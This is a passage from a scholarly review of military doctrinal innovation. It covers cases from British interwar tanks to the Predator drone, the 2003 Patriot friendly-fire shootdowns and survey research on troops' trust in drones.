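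Britain after 1918 fits the description well. Its empire covered a quarter of the world's land, but within a year of the Armistice its army shrank from 3.5 million men to 800,000, and to 350,000 a year later. From 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The army's net budget fell by a quarter between 1922 and 1926.

The military writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart offered a way out. Fast tanks, fighting almost alone, would break through to the enemy's headquarters and supplies, and they would also police the empire with fewer men. The army tested the idea repeatedly:

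- In 1927 an experimental mechanized force tried to seize high ground, but an infantry division marched overnight and got there first.
- In 1928 the same division, reinforced with some tanks, armored cars and artillery, held the armored force to a stalemate.
- In 1934 a mixed force of tanks, infantry and guns raided behind enemy lines and found mines and anti-tank guns blocking its retreat.

Liddell Hart concluded from the 1928 exercise that slower vehicles had held the tanks back, so the force needed more tanks and less of everything else. When the 1934 exercise went badly, the tank officers blamed the commander. Critics said that tanks broke down often and that anti-tank guns would stop them, as German guns had done in the First World War. But the British Army had already issued primers, in 1929 and 1931, that described tank brigades winning battles without other arms. The last prewar design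 for the armored division had one infantry battalion, but four became standard during the war.

Kuo then examines how the doctrine fared in North Africa between February 1941 and November 1942. The British had more infantry, tanks and artillery at the start of almost every battle, and open desert suited their theory, but they lost for sixteen months. German commanders drew British tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns, and the British infantry and artillery that could have dealt with those guns were usually in the rear or untrained for the task. Results improved from July 1942 as commanders returned to the methods of 1918. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein, Bernard Montgomery spent almost two months drilling infantry, artillery and tanks together. He forecast a battle of ten to twelve days with 13,000 casualties, and it lasted twelve days with 13,110 casualties.

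There is good evidence that Britain did innovate and that its innovation hurt it. Kuo finds that every chief of the army's general staff in the period accepted mechanization, which also weakens Kier's account of a British officer corps that cared more for drill and ceremony than for technology.

The evidence for Kuo's claim about speed is weaker. The British did not rush, taking more than ten years to go from the first trials to the armored division. The problem was that the army wrote its primers after two discouraging exercises and then explained away a third. An army that moved faster but took its own test results seriously might have done better. The recovery in 1942 also had other causes. By the Second Battle of El Alamein, the British had nearly twice as many tanks as the Germans, including new American ones, and the Germans were short of fuel. Kuo also concedes that the German comparison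 does not directly test the theory, because it shows only that a better outcome was possible without the mismatch. Germany also had money for rearmament from the 1930s, which Britain lacked.

*An Adaptive, Innovative ADF*, an article published by the Australian Army's research center, gives the fullest reply. It accepts the British case but argues that the right speed of change depends on how soon war is likely and how easily the force could undo the change. Small drones cost little and replace nothing, so an army can adopt them quickly and drop them if they disappoint. A new type of regiment takes years to build or undo, so it deserves slower checks. The article also separates tests of whether a weapon works from rules about fairness to competing suppliers, and suggests cutting delay from the supplier rules. To stop enthusiasts from reinterpreting failure, it proposes that each project's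 developers write down in advance which results would end the project, a rule the British tank officers did not have in 1934.

Other scholars doubt that haste is the bigger danger. Andrew Krepinevich argues that disruptive innovation determines the fates of great powers, in a book reviewed in Overy's *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024). If so, being late is much more dangerous than Kuo allows. By contrast, *Anything you can do* (The Signal, 2025) reports Matthew Tattar's finding that rivals copy and counter new weapons so fast that the advantage of having them first soon fades. This supports Kuo's view of large gambles on one invention, though a force still has to keep adapting to copy its rivals.

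Kuo's argument has already been used in an ongoing dispute over the US Marine Corps. In 2020 the Corps published Force Design 2030, a plan to give up its tanks and much of its cannon artillery for missiles and small units on islands in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *Marine Generals* quotes Kuo to call the plan harmful innovation. *Marine Force Design* (Work 2023), by a former deputy secretary of defense, defends the changes as overdue. Kuo said more mildly that it remains to be seen whether the Corps' new littoral regiments close the gap between missions and forces. Only a war in the Pacific could settle that question, so Kuo's theory is of limited use to a commandant who has to decide now.

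### Aircraft carriers and careers for aviators

The American carrier is the standard example of a doctrinal change that took a generation and succeeded, unlike the British tank, where doctrine changed too eagerly. The US Navy commissioned its first carrier, the *Langley*, in 1922. The lag from then to the doctrine of 1943 was 21 years, while Rosen counts 24 years from the first discussions. Even the 21-year figure is an upper limit, because the fleet had written tactical orders for carrier aircraft by 1941.

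The career path for naval aviators developed in steps. Congress created the Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and Moffett ran it until 1933. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers and naval air stations for officers with aviation qualifications. Officers who wanted to command a carrier now had to qualify as pilots or at least as observers. Ernest King, who commanded the whole Navy in the Second World War, earned his wings in 1927 at 48, and William Halsey earned his in 1935 at 52. The Navy turned some of its senior officers into aviators, so it did not have to wait for its young pilots to become admirals.

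Those officers also had results to show. Joseph Reeves, commanding the *Langley*'s aircraft in the mid-1920s, crowded the deck and sped up launches until the ship could operate about three times as many planes. In a 1929 fleet exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main force and launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal.

The Royal Navy had a head start in carrier aviation, but the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on British carriers from 1918 until the late 1930s, and naval officers who specialized in flying had few routes to the top. Rosen's theory explains this difference between the two navies better than rival theories do. However, Rosen doubts that civilians can create a promotion path, and Congress wrote the 1926 rule. It did so partly in response to General Billy Mitchell, an Army airman who was campaigning to put all military aviation in a separate service. The threat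 from a rival service seems to have made admirals more willing to promote their own aviators.

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor crippled the battleships and left the carriers as the fleet's main striking force. This shock, which Posen would point to, probably explains why doctrine built around carriers arrived in 1943 rather than a few years later, but it would have had little effect without the ships, pilots and admirals the Navy had developed over the previous twenty years.

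Part of the delay was also reasonable. Aircraft of the early 1920s could not carry heavy enough bombs far enough to replace a battleship's guns, so a navy that scrapped its battleships then would have taken a serious risk. The delay also fits Horowitz's theory, since carriers required both heavy spending and major organizational change.

### Submarines and the order of 7 December 1941

About four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, the Navy Department ordered the fleet to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan". American submarines could now sink Japanese merchant ships without warning.

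American submarine crews had trained mainly to attack heavy warships, which the Navy's 1939 submarine doctrine made their main target. A 1930 treaty that the United States had signed required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship. American objections to German submarine attacks had helped bring the country into the First World War. In peacetime exercises, umpires penalized captains whose submarines were spotted by aircraft or destroyers, and many captains learned to attack cautiously from deep water.

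The Navy's order to wage unrestricted warfare against Japan was less sudden than it looks. Historian Joel Holwitt's *Execute against Japan* (2009) showed that naval leaders had been considering it in secret for months, while the public rules in November 1941 still indicated that the United States would not do it. The Navy changed its policy in an afternoon because the admirals had already thought it through and needed no new equipment.

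Results took much longer. The standard torpedo ran about ten feet too deep and its detonators often failed, and the Navy did not fix all the faults until the autumn of 1943. It also replaced nearly a third of its submarine captains in 1942, many for lack of results. Rosen stresses the arrival of younger commanders. Crews used patrol reports to pass on what they learned, and the submarine force issued a revised doctrine in February 1944. By the end of the war, submarines had sunk more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

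Doctrine for the new mission lagged by about two years and two months, though the capability had existed for decades. Before 1941, nobody trained for the mission because law and policy had ruled it out. The usual explanations, a conservative service or a slow drafting office, do not account for that earlier delay.

One message ended a treaty commitment on submarine warfare that had shaped training for eleven years, leaving no time to prepare the training, tests or limits that would normally go with a new mission. At the Nuremberg trials, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, testified in writing that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from the first day of the war in the Pacific. The tribunal took this into account and did not base the German admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the submarine rules.

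### The Pentomic division

In the 1950s the US Army changed fast, as critics of military bureaucracy usually ask. The United States had cut its forces by some 85 percent in the two years after 1945, while the Soviet Union had not. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how Washington then relied on nuclear weapons to keep its commitments in Europe and Asia without a wartime army. The Army set out its doctrine for the tactical use of atomic weapons in a 1951 manual, two years before its first atomic cannon reached Europe.

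Starting in 1956, General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, replaced the infantry division's three regiments with five smaller "battle groups", hence the name "Pentomic". The groups were meant to spread out so that one nuclear strike could not destroy several of them, gather to attack, and then spread out again. An infantry division shrank from roughly 17,500 men to fewer than 14,000. The 101st Airborne Division converted in 1956, and the rest of the active Army by 1958.

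The pentomic division worked badly on paper and in exercises. Its commander had to control five groups and many supporting units directly, with radios too weak for the distances. The Army had too few armored carriers to move the infantry quickly. The smaller division also had little ability to sustain combat in a conventional war. In 1961 President Kennedy approved its replacement, the ROAD division, which restored larger brigades with battalions under them, and the Army had converted by the mid-1960s.

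As Bacevich argued, the Army's rivalry with the Air Force for money best explains this case. Civilian intervention, which Posen emphasizes, also mattered, since the change followed President Eisenhower's nuclear policy and the reversal followed Kennedy's arrival. Rosen's theory explains only why the change didn't last. Colonels commanded battle groups and captains commanded companies, with no command in between. This removed the battalion commands on which majors and lieutenant colonels had built their careers, so few officers had a professional reason to defend the design.

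Kuo's doctoral dissertation, *Military Magic*, compares the Pentomic and ROAD divisions as one of three tests of the theory. The theory fits the start of the Pentomic case, when the Army had large commitments and a small budget and bet on one technology. *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF* calls the division a relatively harmless failure, presumably because no enemy ever attacked it. The Army lost several years and much effort, but it could go back because people still remembered the old organization. The Australian article recommends quick adoption that is easy to reverse, so the case does not fully support either work.

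### From Active Defense to AirLand Battle

The Army's next large rewrite went better, and it also came before the equipment was ready. Under Active Defense, the 1976 doctrine for Europe, commanders were to mass forces near the border and win the first battle by moving battalions sideways into the path of the main attack. General Donn Starry helped write it, then took command of a corps in Germany that would have had to use it. He came to doubt it would work, because Soviet armies planned to attack in successive waves, and a defender that stopped the first would be too weakened to meet the second.

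Starry took over the Army's Training and Doctrine Command in 1977. Officers had criticized Active Defense in professional journals as too passive and too focused on firepower. A small team at Fort Leavenworth wrote a new version of Field Manual 100-5, which appeared in August 1982. The new doctrine, which the Army called AirLand Battle, called for commanders to strike the later Soviet waves deep behind the front while still fighting the first, and to seize the initiative wherever they could.

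Some of the equipment the doctrine required did not exist yet. Commanders needed to find and hit moving columns well beyond artillery range, but the radar aircraft and long-range missile the Army wanted for this, JSTARS and ATACMS, first saw combat in 1991. By the usual measure, the doctrinal lag was about minus nine years. The new M1 tank, by contrast, was already reaching units when the manual came out.

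War on the Rocks attributes such changes to two features of the Army. The doctrine command has often set up "incubators", small groups outside the normal bureaucracy that can think about future wars without defending current practice. "Advocacy networks" are the journals, schools and professional associations in which other officers criticize a draft and come to support it. AirLand Battle had both, whereas DePuy's small team wrote Active Defense largely behind closed doors, and the criticism came after publication. The British reformers Kuo describes also debated vigorously, but senior officers sided with the enthusiasts before the critics' points had been tested. Open debate seems to help only if someone in authority is still willing to change the draft.

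Zisk's theory fits the direction of the change, since the Army designed its new manual to counter the way Soviet forces planned to attack. It explains the timing less well, because Soviet officers had planned to attack in waves long before 1976. The fear of defeat that Posen emphasizes explains the urgency after Vietnam, but the Army suffered no new defeat between the two manuals. The promotion paths in Rosen's theory played no visible part. The simplest explanation of the timing may be that the Army revised the manual on its ordinary schedule, since six years is a normal interval between editions of its top manuals.

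The 1991 Gulf War is only partial proof that AirLand Battle worked. The Army wrote the doctrine to stop a numerically superior Soviet attack in Germany, but used it to attack a weaker Iraqi army in open desert, with months to prepare and control of the air. Supporters still treat the war as proof, and the Marine generals in The National Interest cite it as a success, in contrast to harmful innovation.

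### Scoring the theories

The table scores each theory on each case. "Timing" means the theory helps explain when doctrine changed, and "direction" means it helps explain what the new doctrine was. The tank column covers all three countries, and the AirLand Battle column covers the change from 1976 to 1982.

| Explanation | Tanks | Carriers | Submarines | Pentomic division | AirLand Battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
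| Shock, threat or civilian pressure, Posen | Timing | Timing | Timing | Both | Direction |
| Promotion paths, Rosen | Direction | Both | Timing | Neither | Neither |
| A rival's doctrine, Zisk | Neither | Neither | Neither | Direction | Direction |
| Culture, Kier and Adamsky | Direction | Neither | Neither | Neither | Direction |
| Rivalry between and within services | Direction | Timing | Neither | Both | Neither |
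| Cost of adoption, Horowitz | Neither | Timing | Timing | Neither | Neither |
| Change from below, Grissom | Direction | Direction | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Uncertainty about the technology | Neither | Timing | Timing | Neither | Neither |
| Secrecy | Neither | Neither | Timing | Neither | Neither |
| Drafting cycle | Neither | Neither | Timing | Neither | Timing |

Some of the scores are debatable. Posen gets "timing" for tanks because Germany rewrote its doctrine after the defeat of 1918 and Britain after its defeats in the desert. But Posen's theory does not explain why Britain adopted all-tank brigades in 1929, without a defeat or an urgent threat. Rosen gets "direction" for tanks because Britain's Royal Tank Corps gave tank officers a separate career, and they used their influence to shape the armored division around tanks alone. A promotion path can therefore speed up a bad idea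 as well as a good one. Zisk scores nothing on tanks because French officers knew about the panzer divisions from 1935 but waited more than four years to form heavy armored divisions.

Shocks and civilian pressure explain timing more often than any other factor in the table. Promotion paths matter most where a new weapon requires a new kind of senior officer, as the carrier did. Culture and a rival's doctrine explain only direction, so they help predict what an army will write but are little help in predicting how late it will be. Uncertainty, cost and the drafting cycle each explain timing in two cases and require fewer assumptions about officers' motives.

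### What the cases cannot show

Seven of the ten explanations account for the timing of the change in the submarine column, so that case cannot help anyone choose among those seven. The whole comparison shares this weakness, and it rests on only five cases, four of them American.

Hindsight also affects the scores. Finding a shock that preceded a change is much easier than predicting which defeats will lead to change. The Army responded to its defeat in Vietnam mainly by rewriting its doctrine for Europe. A stricter test would fix the predictions before looking at the dates, but nobody can now do that for cases this famous.

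War on the Rocks' *Buggy Whips and Segways* lists the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s, airships that launched small planes, among military inventions that never met a real need. Kuo notes that Rosen reported finding "no clear-cut cases of bad innovation in the United States military". The Pentomic division looks like such a case, so Rosen's finding depends partly on what a scholar counts as bad innovation.

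Battles are also a poor test of doctrine. France may have lost with a workable doctrine that it executed badly, and the nuclear war for which the Army designed the Pentomic division never happened. The cases are weakest as evidence on Kuo's question of how often waiting is the right choice, because historians have a record of the weapons that services adopted too late and of a few that they adopted too soon, but almost no record of those that a cautious staff rejected and never needed.

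## How drones and automated weapons were adopted

The US Air Force tried drones, rejected them and later needed them. It flew more than 3,400 combat missions with drones in the 1960s and 1970s, closed its drone group in 1979, and in 2001 went to war with a drone that fired missiles. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), which draws on declassified documents and interviews, is the fullest account of the years before 2000. One of its main conclusions is that Air Force pilots did not hold drones back, though Ehrhard was a retired Air Force colonel advising the service's chief of staff when the study appeared.

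### The Lightning Bug

In September 1959 two Air Force reconnaissance officers discussed what would happen if the Soviet Union captured the pilot of a U-2 spy plane. A contractor suggested putting cameras in the jet-powered drones that fighter pilots used for target practice. The manufacturer, Ryan Aeronautical, made a formal proposal in mid-April 1960. Two weeks later a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2.

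The Air Force and the CIA both backed a reconnaissance drone, but Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, withheld funding to protect a new manned spy plane. The project continued because the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), a secret agency created in 1961 to run spy satellites and aircraft, paid for a cheaper version outside the Air Force budget. The work went through Big Safari, an Air Force office that modified small numbers of aircraft with little paperwork. Ryan Aeronautical got a contract in February 1962 to convert four target drones and had the system ready in 91 days.

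Finding somebody to fly it was harder. The head of Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft", according to the officer who led the briefings. Several offices in Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also said no before its director of operations accepted.

The drone, later called Lightning Bug, flew its first operational mission over China on 20 August 1964. The first seven missions brought back two reels of film. Strategic Air Command sent its senior maintenance general to fix the unit or shut it down, and by 1972 the drones were about 90 percent reliable. They also flew missions that no commander would give a pilot. In February 1966, one flew into the path of a Soviet-built missile over North Vietnam and transmitted the missile's guidance and fuzing signals until the explosion destroyed the drone. Those signals let American engineers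 build better jammers. During the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, when cloud kept most reconnaissance jets on the ground, drones flew 77 sorties and manned RF-4Cs flew 12.

Drones were a small and expensive success in the Vietnam War. They flew 12 percent of reconnaissance sorties in 1972 and about 3 percent over the whole war. Before the 1973 ceasefire, they photographed fewer than half of their planned targets, mostly because they drifted off course. Each mission needed a launch aircraft, nearly 30 people and a helicopter to catch the drone in mid-air as it came down by parachute.

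### The cuts of the 1970s

By then the fighter commanders wanted drones too. They complained that Strategic Air Command answered their requests too slowly, and they spent ten years trying to take over the program. They gained control of it on 1 July 1976. Less than three years later the Air Force disbanded the drone group and had no operational drones left.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) left the drone program in 1974 because satellites did most of what it wanted. The drones then had to compete for ordinary Air Force money and prove useful for a war in Europe, where Soviet air defenses were much stronger and skies were often overcast. An Air Force study in 1973 estimated that a drone force for jamming enemy radar would need eight launch aircraft and 25 recovery helicopters to fly 18 sorties a day, and would cost $35.3 million a year to run. A wing of 72 F-4 fighters cost $25 million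 a year and could fly hundreds of sorties a day. Soviet jammers could also have cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and European air traffic controllers would not give unmanned aircraft regular access to their airspace. The SALT II arms control treaty of 1979 would have counted the planned armed drone against American limits on nuclear cruise missiles, although it had no nuclear role.

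Ehrhard thinks the NRO's generous funding also did damage. It got the drones built, but it hid their cost and left the regular Air Force with few officers who knew how to use them or had reason to defend them. Intelligence agencies accounted for more than 40 percent of US drone spending between 1960 and 2000. Drones had ample funding but offered officers no career path, a problem Rosen would recognize.

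### From Amber to the Predator

The Predator drone originated outside the military services. In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which takes technical risks that the services won't, hired the designer Abraham Karem to build a light, propeller-driven drone called Amber. In 1988 it flew for nearly 40 hours. Congress had meanwhile moved drone funding into one joint office to reduce duplication, and Amber lost its funding as a result. The Navy, its main military sponsor, did not fight to keep it. Karem kept working on a simpler version, which a larger contractor bought and the CIA later flew over Bosnia.

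The war in the former Yugoslavia created a demand for video from aircraft that could stay overhead all day. Staff working for the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary ordered a bigger version of an existing drone, with almost no input from the services. The new aircraft, the Predator, first flew in July 1994 and was over the Balkans a year later. It used GPS to find its position and a satellite link to reach its operators, which solved two problems that had troubled every earlier design.

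Ehrhard compares the reasoning behind these arrangements to Posen's view that civilians have to force change on conservative armed forces. From 1993 to 1998, a civilian-controlled office in the Pentagon held the services' budgets for reconnaissance aircraft. Ehrhard judges the office a failure because it alienated the services and never fielded the battlefield drone that was its top priority. But he also says the Predator would never have been built if the services had been left in charge. Civilian pressure seems to have got a drone into the air but done little to make a service look after it.

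The Air Force and the Navy both refused to operate the Predator drone over Bosnia, so an Army-led unit did. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, then changed his mind because he saw that someone was going to field it and did not trust the Army to fly it. The Air Force formed a Predator squadron in the summer of 1995, before it had won the dispute over which service should own the aircraft, and took over operations in September 1996.

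The Predator was close to a prototype when the Air Force received it. Pentagon testers had found it deficient in reliability, documentation and support for pilot training. The Air Force had pilots, a squadron and an aircraft with combat experience, but much of the written material that normally comes with a new aircraft did not exist. Lieutenant Colonel Steven Hampton, the squadron's first operational commander, recalled that they had to "start from scratch", even on the procedures for test flights after an engine overhaul.

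### Arming it

In the 1999 war over Kosovo, commanders watched Serbian tanks on Predator video and tried to describe the surrounding buildings and terrain by radio to pilots who could not see it. The Air Force gave its Big Safari office three weeks to fit the drone with a laser that could mark targets (Whittle, 2011, *Predator's Big Safari*). The office was largely exempt from the usual requirements studies, design reviews and operational tests, and its people aimed for an "80 percent solution".

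On 21 June 2000 General John Jumper, who commanded the Air Force's combat aircraft, ordered Big Safari to fit the Predator with the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile. That month Ehrhard finished a doctoral dissertation in which he doubted the Predator's long-term future. On 7 October 2001 a Predator crew in a control station in the CIA's parking lot in Virginia followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his house in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, ordered the shot, which destroyed a vehicle and killed two men whom the Americans took to be Omar's bodyguards.

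The Predator was ready to use before anyone had settled how an aircraft shared by the CIA and the military fitted into the chain that assigned targets. The journalist Chris Woods reported in *The Atlantic* in 2015 that Air Force commanders in Saudi Arabia were preparing to bomb the compound and did not know about the Predator's shot until they saw the explosion on their screens.

Doctrine took longer to arrive than the drones themselves. The first public joint manual on drones appears to date from August 1993, 29 years after the first Lightning Bug mission and before anyone had armed the Predator. A tactics manual shared by all the services followed in August 2006, nearly five years after the strike near Kandahar. Both delays are upper limits, because Strategic Air Command must have had classified procedures for the Lightning Bug, and Predator crews had written tactics of their own. Still,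 five years is longer than a manual normally takes to draft, and the number of drones was growing quickly. By 2008 the US military had more than 5,000, 25 times as many as in 2001.

Careers for drone pilots also lagged. The Air Force had staffed its drones mostly with pilots borrowed from other aircraft, and it did not create a specialty for officers who flew only drones until around 2010. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that most promotion boards since 2006 had advanced drone pilots at below-average rates. If Rosen is right, this should have slowed the growth of doctrine, but it did not slow drone purchases. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 and was still flying its larger successor, the Reaper, in 2022.

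### Beliefs and service identities

Cost and engineering explain much of this history, but the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) that they don't explain enough. They examine more than a century of unmanned American weapons, including mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as well as drones, to explain why some became popular while others languished. On their podcast about the book, they call it a myth that technology advances independently of human choices.

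*The Hand Behind Unmanned*, as reviewed by Coventry (2026), argues that two beliefs shaped weapons buying. The first is that military technology advances in sudden leaps and the first to move wins. The second is that the public will not tolerate casualties, so it is worth taking Americans off the battlefield. Influential people work these beliefs into budgets, and they succeed most often at turning points such as the end of a war. Each service's culture then affects which weapons it accepts. A service of aviators, for example, might welcome a drone that helps its pilots but be less receptive to one that competes with them.

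Fear of casualties poorly explains what happened to drones in the 1970s, when it was as strong as it has ever been. North Vietnam had used captured airmen as bargaining chips and returned 591 American prisoners in 1973. Officials and members of Congress liked the idea of aircraft with no crew to capture, and the Air Force spent heavily on prototypes, but by 1979 it had canceled them all. Fear of casualties helped fund the experiments, but the drones did not work in European weather.

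Service identity is a better explanation. Around 1970 the Air Force sponsored Compass Dwell, a propeller-driven drone based on a sailplane, which took off from a runway and stayed up for almost 28 hours. It resembled the later Predator. The Air Force canceled it in 1973 in favor of Compass Cope, a jet that would fly much higher. Ehrhard mainly blames European air traffic rules, and adds that bomber commanders worried about weather and enemy fighters at Compass Dwell's altitude. But Compass Cope had to climb through the same airspace and met the same air traffic objection. Ehrhard concedes that a propeller did not fit the service's image of a futuristic aircraft. The air-launched cruise missile also supports Schneider and Macdonald's identity explanation. It worked and needed no radio link or recovery helicopter, but the Air Force resisted it because it threatened the B-1 bomber, and civilians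 forced the service to adopt it.

Bomber generals built up long-range ballistic missiles for decades, even though these threatened the bomber more than any drone did. Ehrhard uses this case to argue that pilots did not reject machines just for lacking a cockpit. In Ehrhard's view, officers who had fought for an independent Air Force did not want another service to control such weapons. This explanation is still about identity, but it differs from the familiar story of pilots protecting their jobs.

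Ehrhard's claim that he found no pilot resistance "of any consequence" is harder to accept in full. The same study records the fighter command's flat refusal in 1962 and a senior fighter pilot's remark in the 1990s that budget cuts left no room for "anything but shooters". Ehrhard treats such remarks as prejudice against reconnaissance and other support work. He may well be right, but most drones did support work, so the prejudice still hurt them.

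On this evidence, technology best explains when drones became useful. GPS and satellite links arrived just before the Predator succeeded, and a change in beliefs could not have supplied them in 1975. Beliefs are more useful for explaining which designs the Air Force pursued before then, and why it took a war, pressure from the defense secretary's staff and the fear of an Army takeover to make it want a working drone. A cleaner test of the two explanations would need a drone that was cheap, proven and still unwanted. The Predator of 1995 comes close, but it was not yet proven.

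### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People fly Predator-type drones remotely and select every target. The Patriot, an Army air-defense system, is much more automated. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software uses their movement to classify them into types such as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles. In semi-automatic mode a soldier must order each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches unless a soldier stops it. The Army wanted the automatic mode because a crew may have only seconds to react to a ballistic missile.

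Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

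The British inquiry, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. It covered weapons from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq might have had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of challenge.
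- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
- The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practiced against generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

A person made that decision, at least formally. The 2 April shootdown was different. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters controlling several batteries saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and interference between radars placed close together may have created the false track. An officer ordered the launchers brought from standby to ready, meaning to prepare for a shot. One battery was set to automatic, so its computer launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant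 Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot had fired a missile at a Patriot radar after the aircraft's instruments showed that the radar had locked on to it, but nobody died.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technical matters, reported that Patriot had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles. It also found that electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked badly, that batteries had too little information about other air traffic, and that the way crews operated the system did not suit the war. Crews relied heavily on automatic operation, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many friendly aircraft passing that many radars, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody.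 The panel wanted soldiers to have more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army after the war, wrote in 2017 that classification problems had appeared in tests before the war, and that the Army had treated automated operation as needing less skill from soldiers. In practice it needed more, because a supervisor has to know when the computer is likely to be wrong.

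The Army had published manuals for Patriot well before 2003, but the manuals and training assumed heavy enemy missile attacks, and the people who wrote them seem to have expected the software to be right more often than it was. Measuring doctrinal lag from first use to first manual would show almost none and miss this problem. A better measure would be the time since the Army last compared what crews were taught with how the software performed in tests.

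Overriding an automated system when it is right can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a survey experiment on cadets' trust in algorithms, cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under great stress, overrode it. Simply distrusting the machine would therefore have been a poor lesson for soldiers to take from Patriot.

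### Software acquisition and accidents

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for the causes of such accidents in decisions made while the software was being developed, years before anyone fires a weapon. He argues that two older theories miss these decisions. Both concentrate on the organization that operates a system. One holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because small faults combine in unforeseen ways. The other holds that disciplined, well-trained organizations can avoid them.

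The US military traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials wrote down every requirement at the start, contractors spent years building to it, and operators couldn't examine the software closely until near the end. By then a confusing display or a bad assumption was expensive to change, so crews had to work around it. In an iterative method, developers give operators early versions and revise them in response to complaints.

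Ding applies this approach to the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, in which ten sailors died after the crew lost track of which console was steering the ship. According to the Navy's investigation of the *Vincennes*, the crew believed the airliner was diving toward them when it was climbing, and the ship's large displays did not show altitude. Kahn and colleagues count the case as misplaced distrust of a machine, while Ding's approach also takes into account that the machine was hard to read. Ding contrasts these cases with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, when Air Force programmers kept mission-planning software running by altering it during the operation.

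Four cases can't show how often waterfall methods lead to accidents, especially since the same methods produced many systems that never had a famous accident. Some of the causes in 2003 also had little to do with software development, such as the battery's missing radios and the Tornado's faulty identification equipment. Ding's argument is strongest on the classification rules, because the Army had evidence before the war that they were flawed and was slow to act on it.

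Ding's remedy has to address the problems that iterative development creates for doctrine. Each software change can make part of a manual wrong, and a crew that trained on last year's version may not know what the new one will do on its own. Commanders in Bosnia got the Predator quickly and learned a lot by flying it, but Hampton's squadron still had to write its own procedures from scratch.

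## What surveys and experiments show about military attitudes

The history of drones does not settle how much soldiers' distrust slowed the adoption of unmanned and automated weapons. Since 2014 a few political scientists have asked soldiers and officers directly, mostly through survey experiments, which randomly vary the details of a scenario and compare the answers. If military culture resists autonomy, the answers should reflect that resistance.

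### Air-strike controllers and drones

Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 American joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, who direct air strikes near friendly troops from the ground. They asked whether the controllers preferred manned or remotely piloted aircraft in a range of situations. When both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, 63 percent preferred a manned aircraft. In interviews, controllers chose one manned A-10 attack plane over ten flown remotely. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that the controllers wanted "pilots with skin in the game" (quoted in War on the Rocks).

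Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, blamed unfamiliarity. Howard had directed both drones and manned aircraft for Marine reconnaissance troops in Iraq. The two argued that few controllers outside special operations had worked with armed drones before about 2010, and that the Marines still had no armed drones. They also found only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone killing or injuring American troops by mistake, compared with dozens for manned aircraft, which were more numerous.

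Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, tested this explanation on their own data. Controllers who had directed an armed drone in combat did not differ significantly in their preferences from those who hadn't. Drones made up an average of 20 percent of the aircraft that respondents had directed. Respondents above that average liked drones slightly more, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about three times in ten. Controllers who had more contact than usual with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and controllers who already liked drones may have sought out the crews.

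The survey therefore neither confirms nor rules out unfamiliarity as the cause. Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A cultural objection would be easiest to see in controllers who were very confident in drones but still unwilling to use them. But they could not find the level of confidence at which trust begins, and suggested that confidence in the drones of the time might have been below that level. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), a reply published by the think tank CNAS, accepted that the drones of the time had important limitations but predicted that troops would learn to trust them.

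The 63 percent figure is also weak evidence about the military as a whole, because Macdonald and Schneider used a snowball sample, in which participants help recruit others. A person flew every aircraft in the survey, so the controllers were objecting to a pilot's distance from the fight, not to a machine that chooses targets.

### Senior officers and AI

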